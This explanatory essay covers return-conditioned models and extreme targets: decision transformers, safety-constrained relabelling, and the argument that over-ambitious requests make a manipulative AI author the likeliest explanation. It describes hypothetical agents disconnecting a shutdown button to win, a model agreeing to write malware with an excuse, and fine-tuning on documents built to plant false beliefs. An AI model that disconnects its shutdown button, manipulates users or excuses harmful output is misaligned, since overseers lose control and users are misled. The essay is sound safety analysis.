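Raymond D answered that an action can remain unlikely even if the model understands that it helps. In one example, 99% of agents begin by slapping a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them. Half of the agents that slap it go on to win, as do half of those that don't. The model correctly learns that most winners slap the button, and copies them. Raymond D was also unsure how models generalise strategies beyond their data, and called this partly an empirical question.

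The answer is right for actions that are rare enough. If only one agent in a billion disconnected the button, about 0.002% of the agents that survived 1,000 steps would have done so. That share depends on how rare disconnecting the button is compared with surviving by luck, and a higher target makes surviving by luck rarer. At 2,000 steps, the chance of surviving by luck is about 1 in 540 million, so even if only one agent in a million disconnected the button, over 99% of survivors would have done so. If an action has any probability above zero, a high enough target makes it likely.

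Raymond D suggests lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely actions likelier and unlikely ones rarer. This helps with small risks that add up. A 0.1% chance of disconnecting the button at each of 1,000 steps comes to 63% over the game, and halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts that to about 0.1%. But the same change would raise the 96% in the commenter's case to 99.8%.

Another reader noted that repeated retraining could produce the same behaviour without an extreme target. Agents that disconnect the button are slightly overrepresented among the winners, so each new model trained on the previous winners disconnects it slightly more often. In the version with a 1% risk per game, the share of agents that disconnect the button would take almost 690 rounds of retraining to grow from 1 in 1,000 to half. An extreme target could have a larger effect in a single step.

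### When the target conflicts with a safety limit

The shutdown game is a thought experiment, but *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tests a related conflict on simulated robots. Its model receives both a target return and a limit on cost, which counts violations such as leaving a permitted area or moving too fast. The two conflict when the target is higher than the return of any recorded episode at that cost, even if each number is common on its own.

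Liu and colleagues held the cost limit fixed and raised the target return. Without a correction in training, the achieved return rose and then levelled off, but the cost kept rising and eventually passed the limit, which a plot of return alone would not show.

Their correction adds relabelled examples to the training data. Each example attaches a conflicting pair of targets to the highest-return recorded episode that stayed within the cost limit. This teaches the model to give up return before safety, and its cost stayed under the limit even at large target returns. In the main comparison, across five tasks, average cost was 0.72 times the limit with relabelling and 1.54 times without it. Average return was slightly lower with relabelling, at 83.0 against 85.0 on a scale where 100 is the best recorded episode. An ordinary decision transformer with an added cost target did even worse. On one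 car task, it beat the best recorded return, but its cost was nearly 12 times the limit.

Unsafe behaviour was common in these datasets, which deliberately covered a wide range of costs, so imitating them did little to keep the model safe. The conflicting targets were absent from the data, so the experiment can't show that the model predicted correctly. But the episodes with the highest returns tended to have high costs, and a model could reasonably infer that an even higher return would involve exceeding the cost limit.

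Relabelling also depends on a record of violations at every step. In the shutdown game, it would work only if the designers had recognised disconnecting the button as a violation and logged it.

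## Why might the danger grow with more capable predictive models?

If a network is trained only on data from a simulated robot, few things could explain an unusually high return, perhaps a better gait or a glitch in the simulator. A large language model is trained on text about people, companies, frauds and other AI systems, so many more things could explain an exceptional result, and a user might not want the model to imitate all of them.

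*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that extreme requests become more dangerous as models improve. It treats a language model as a predictive model of the world, which takes the text it receives as an observation and predicts what would be observed next. Its main example is a request for a full solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The paper is mostly about prompts, but its argument also applies to a target return if the model treats that number as an observation. The argument is theoretical, although researchers have since tested some of its premises.

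### The likeliest source of an unlikely result

The argument runs as follows:

1. The user shows the model evidence of an exceptional result, such as the title of a paper that solves alignment.
2. The model infers which situations could have produced that evidence. Each situation counts in proportion to how common it is and how often it would lead to such a result.
3. The model continues the text as it would continue in those situations.

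If people often produce results of a given quality, the most likely author of such a result is a person. As results become more exceptional, a human author becomes less likely, while a powerful AI might produce them easily. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a very strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been exceptional humans, and in 2022 at least one would have been a computer.

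A malign AI author might publish a false solution to alignment to manipulate its readers, and a model that predicts this author's text would pass the manipulation on to the user. This could happen even if the training data contains no text by such an AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing.

Suppose that probability is 1 in 10,000, and that the malign AI could produce any result a user asks for. The table shows how likely the AI is to be the author.

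| How often people produce the result | Probability that the author is the malign AI |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 1% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 time in a million | 99% |

Once a request is less likely than the 1 in 10,000 prior for a malign AI, the malign AI becomes the best explanation for it. The same arithmetic made disconnecting the button likely in the shutdown game, but the training data for that game contained the rare behaviour, whereas here the model would have to supply it from general knowledge. Repeated sampling adds to the risk. If each sample has a 1% chance of coming from the malign AI, a user who draws 100 independent samples has a 63% chance of getting at least one from it.

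These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the AI would produce the requested result every time. Hubinger and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a superintelligence could work out what users will ask for and arrange the evidence to match, but they concede that no AI could do this perfectly. If the AI produced the result only 1 time in 1,000, its share of the one-in-a-million results would fall from 99% to 9%.

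The table also leaves out benign AIs. If the model gave a probability of 1 in 100 to a powerful benign AI that could produce the same results, it would attribute 99% of the one-in-a-million results to that AI and about 1% to the malign one. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that make well-aligned AIs more likely, but this method works best in a world where AI was going to be safe anyway. Hubinger later wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most language models of the time were pretty well aligned, which supports the benign explanation for text like theirs but is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

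### Why better models make it worse

As AI systems write more of the text on the internet, a predictive model should give a higher prior probability to an AI author. If the prior for a malign AI author rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a result that people reach 1 time in 100 and a malign AI almost always reaches would already be about as likely to come from the malign AI as from a person.

The danger also depends on the model's own ability, since a weak model that predicts a manipulative superintelligence will imitate it poorly. Hubinger and colleagues argue, however, that the imitation becomes dangerous long before it is accurate. They compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. That researcher's advice would be unsafe to follow, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

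Better training wouldn't fix this problem, because the model's prediction would be correct, and a better model would carry it out more competently.

### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "capability elicitation frontier" for the point at which a user asks for exactly as much as the model can deliver. Asking for more doesn't improve the results, but it makes a malign author more likely. Suppose the best work a model can do is of a quality that people reach once in 1,000 attempts. With the numbers in the table, a request for that quality carries a 9% risk of a malign author. A request for one-in-a-million quality produces no better work but raises the risk to 99%.

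On this view, a score that levels off as the target return rises is less reassuring than it seemed in the robot experiments, because the model may be imitating a different source at the higher targets.

One proposed safeguard is to ask for less. The user lists requests from most to least probable, measures how well the model does on each, and stops when the results stop improving. For a return-conditioned model, this would mean raising the target return in steps, which needs trial runs, like any tuning of the target. A malign author might also score well on the user's measure, so a rising score doesn't prove that the request is still safe. The method also has an upper limit, because once a model can do things that no group of people could, even a request at the frontier of its abilities implies an AI author.

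In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when the user is careless. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards high reward in general, whereas a decision transformer lets the user name an exact level. A careful user can stay at the frontier, but a careless one can name a level far beyond anything the model has seen. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that using supervised learning makes the method safe, because training on scored episodes may differ too much from the model's original training for its safety properties to carry over.

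In one description, a decision transformer predicts its reward before it produces the output. The version by Chen and colleagues takes the return only as an input. The difference could matter in practice because a model that predicts returns also assigns each one a probability, so a user could check how improbable a target is before requesting it.

### Three ways to choose a target

Hubinger and colleagues compare using a decision transformer carefully to using a quantilizer, which samples from the best fixed fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of maximising. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the user chooses the target return.

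The user picks a fixed return that would be good enough, such as 100. This resembles a satisficer, an agent that stops trying to improve once it reaches an acceptable result. How safe the chosen return is depends on the training data, since a return of 100 may be ordinary in one dataset and absent from another.

**A percentile of past returns.** The user asks for, say, the 95th percentile. This is the quantilizer, because the target is tied to a fraction of recorded behaviour and not to a score. (Strictly, the program should draw a return at random from the top 5%, since the 95th percentile itself picks out only the episodes at the bottom edge of that group.) If the model reproduces the recorded episodes faithfully, there is a limit on how common any behaviour can become:

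P(behaviour | top fraction q) ≤ P(behaviour) / q

If 5% of the training episodes reach the target return (q = 5%), nothing can become more than 20 times as common under conditioning as it was in the data. An unsafe action found in 1 episode in 10,000 would appear in at most 1 in 500. If the target is above every recorded return, q is zero and there is no such limit.

The limit also weakens if the model trains on its own output and the return needed to reach the top 5% rises each round. Three rounds of conditioning on the top 5% of returns could multiply the frequency of a behaviour by up to 8,000, which would take that unsafe action from 1 in 10,000 episodes to 80% of them. Keeping a fixed share of the original data in every round would slow this increase.

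**Exponential weighting.** The program draws the target at random, with probability proportional to

P(return) × exp(return)

Weighting the probability of each target return by the exponential of that return brings the method much closer to maximising. If nearly every episode in the data returned 10 and one in a million returned 30, the target would be 30 about 99.8% of the time. The resulting behaviour maximises the expected return minus a penalty for moving away from the data, which is also the objective of a common form of reinforcement learning. A return that never occurs should get no weight, but a network will rarely estimate its probability as exactly zero, and the exponential can turn a tiny error into a likely target.

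### Language models conditioned on a score

The same technique works on text. Developers collect human ratings, put each rating before the text it describes, and train a language model on the result. A user then prompts the model with a high rating to request text that would earn it. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher ratings.

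The case for conditioning is that RLHF optimizes for the highest score available, even if that means exploiting raters' biases, and tends to make a model's answers more alike. A conditioned model is instead trained to reproduce the whole range of text that earned a given rating. The user can ask for a score that people regularly achieve, which leaves less opportunity to exploit raters' biases. But a whole distribution is harder to learn, so performance tends to be worse. The exploitation also returns as the requested score becomes more extreme.

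*A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* introduces software for training two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to condition their answers on a score. It lists as a possible advantage that a user could request a score of 2 when the highest score in training was 1. The post raises the question of whether the answers would be better, and nobody seems to have published a test.

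The software converts the score s into a list of numbers of the same length as the one that represents a word:

input = s × w + b

where the model learns the lists w and b in training. A score of 2 therefore lies on the same line as 0 and 1, but further along it than any example. Nothing in this formula makes the input for 2 mean "written by a superhuman author". It might just as well mean nothing, or garble the text.

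A simpler method marks each piece of training text as good or bad, so a user can ask for good text but has no marker for anything better. If a tenth of the training text is marked good, asking for good text makes any kind of text at most ten times as common as in the training data. The method therefore behaves like a quantilizer whose fraction the designers fixed in advance. It doesn't distinguish good text from excellent text, and the user can still ask for too much in the rest of the prompt.

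### Prompts that claim extreme ability

Many users ask for too much by telling the model in a prompt that it is a genius. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Cleo Nardo argues that moderate flattery helps and absurd flattery backfires. On the internet, a character introduced as smart and honest is more likely to give correct answers. A character with an IQ of 9,000 almost certainly comes from fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes when the plot requires them. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because that claim is part of the same unreliable text.

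Hubinger and colleagues also note that a model might explain an unlikely prompt as fiction, or as a prompt somebody wrote for an AI. They regard both as lesser problems than a malign author, because both make the output useless rather than dangerous. But the more probability the model gives these explanations, the less it leaves for a malign author. If 1 text in 1,000 were fiction or parody that fits the request, fiction would account for about 91% of the probability for a one-in-a-million result, and the malign AI's share would drop from 99% to 9%.

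A claim of quality is easy to make up in fiction, but a return calculated by a simulator is harder to fake. The possibility that a high return is fictional therefore offers less protection when a model has learned from genuine scores.

Experiments on flattery have mostly tested moderate claims. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) tried 162 personas on factual questions and found that none produced a statistically significant improvement. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details about the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points.

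*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that the effect of expert personas depends on the type of task. They lowered accuracy in all four subject groups of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the shortest persona did the least damage. On a test of open-ended answers, long personas helped with writing and extracting information but hurt coding. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to extra instructions interfering with knowledge from pre-training, an explanation that doesn't involve fiction. These results show that claims of expertise can lower accuracy, but they don't test Nardo's argument, because none of them compares a plausible claim with an absurd one.

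*do self perceived superintelligent llms exhibit misalignment* (2025) tested the effect of a more extreme claim, telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, that it was superintelligent. The project took four days, and its author warns against taking the results too seriously. In 30 text adventures that reward unethical choices, the model behaved slightly worse than with an ordinary prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. It refused more often when given 400 harmful requests.

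In one example, Claude agreed to write malware when given the ordinary prompt, and excused this in its written reasoning by claiming that it couldn't write any that would work. With the superintelligence prompt, it treated the malware as a real threat in its reasoning. The author picked this example because it was interesting, so it may not be typical. Still, it goes against the simplest version of the worry, which is that a model told it is superintelligent will start to act like the malign AIs in its training data. The project didn't measure whether the prompt made Claude's answers more or less accurate.

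### Does a model treat a target as evidence?

The argument depends on the model treating an unusual number or claim as evidence of where the text came from. Hubinger and colleagues offer a few observations of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote a report with a purported solution. The source named in the prompt clearly changed the prediction, although the report did not contain a real solution.

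In another sample, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI that named a human-sounding author at the start but credited "an AI writer" at the end. This fits the idea that the text the model had already written was evidence of an AI author. However, this is only one sample, and OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model, which may have taught it to call itself an AI.

Of their trials, those with dates most resemble conditioning on an out-of-distribution return, because a date can also lie beyond anything in the training data. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. A model this inconsistent is very unlikely to be weighing explanations as the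 table of probabilities assumes. More capable models may be more consistent, which would bring their behavior closer to what the argument describes.

A 2026 experiment, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, tests the predictor premise more directly. Qwen3-32B is Alibaba's open model, fine-tuned to act as an assistant called Qwen. The researchers trained it on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen holds some false belief. A pure predictor should repeat the error when addressed as Qwen and answer correctly when addressed as Claude.

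The model adopted the false beliefs to a moderate extent when the errors were harmless, and much less when they could hurt someone, such as the claim that a toxic gas is safe. It didn't adopt them at all when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. The researchers consider the result negative overall, and conclude that the model mostly behaves as the assistant rather than as a predictor of the assistant.

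The failure in the prompt matters most for target returns, because a user supplies a target in the same way. But the researchers call that part of the experiment crude, and unlike Qwen, a return-conditioned model has learned from many examples what its target means.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stay closer to the predictor view in *The Persona Selection Model*, proposing that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, holds that this basic picture still applies after the later training. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains.

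If they are right, fine-tuning may offer some protection against extreme requests, because it makes the assistant by far the most likely author. A user who tells a chatbot that it is superintelligent would then mostly get the same assistant with a higher estimate of its own abilities, which is roughly what happened with Claude. A pre-trained model that learns only to match text to scores would have no such default author.
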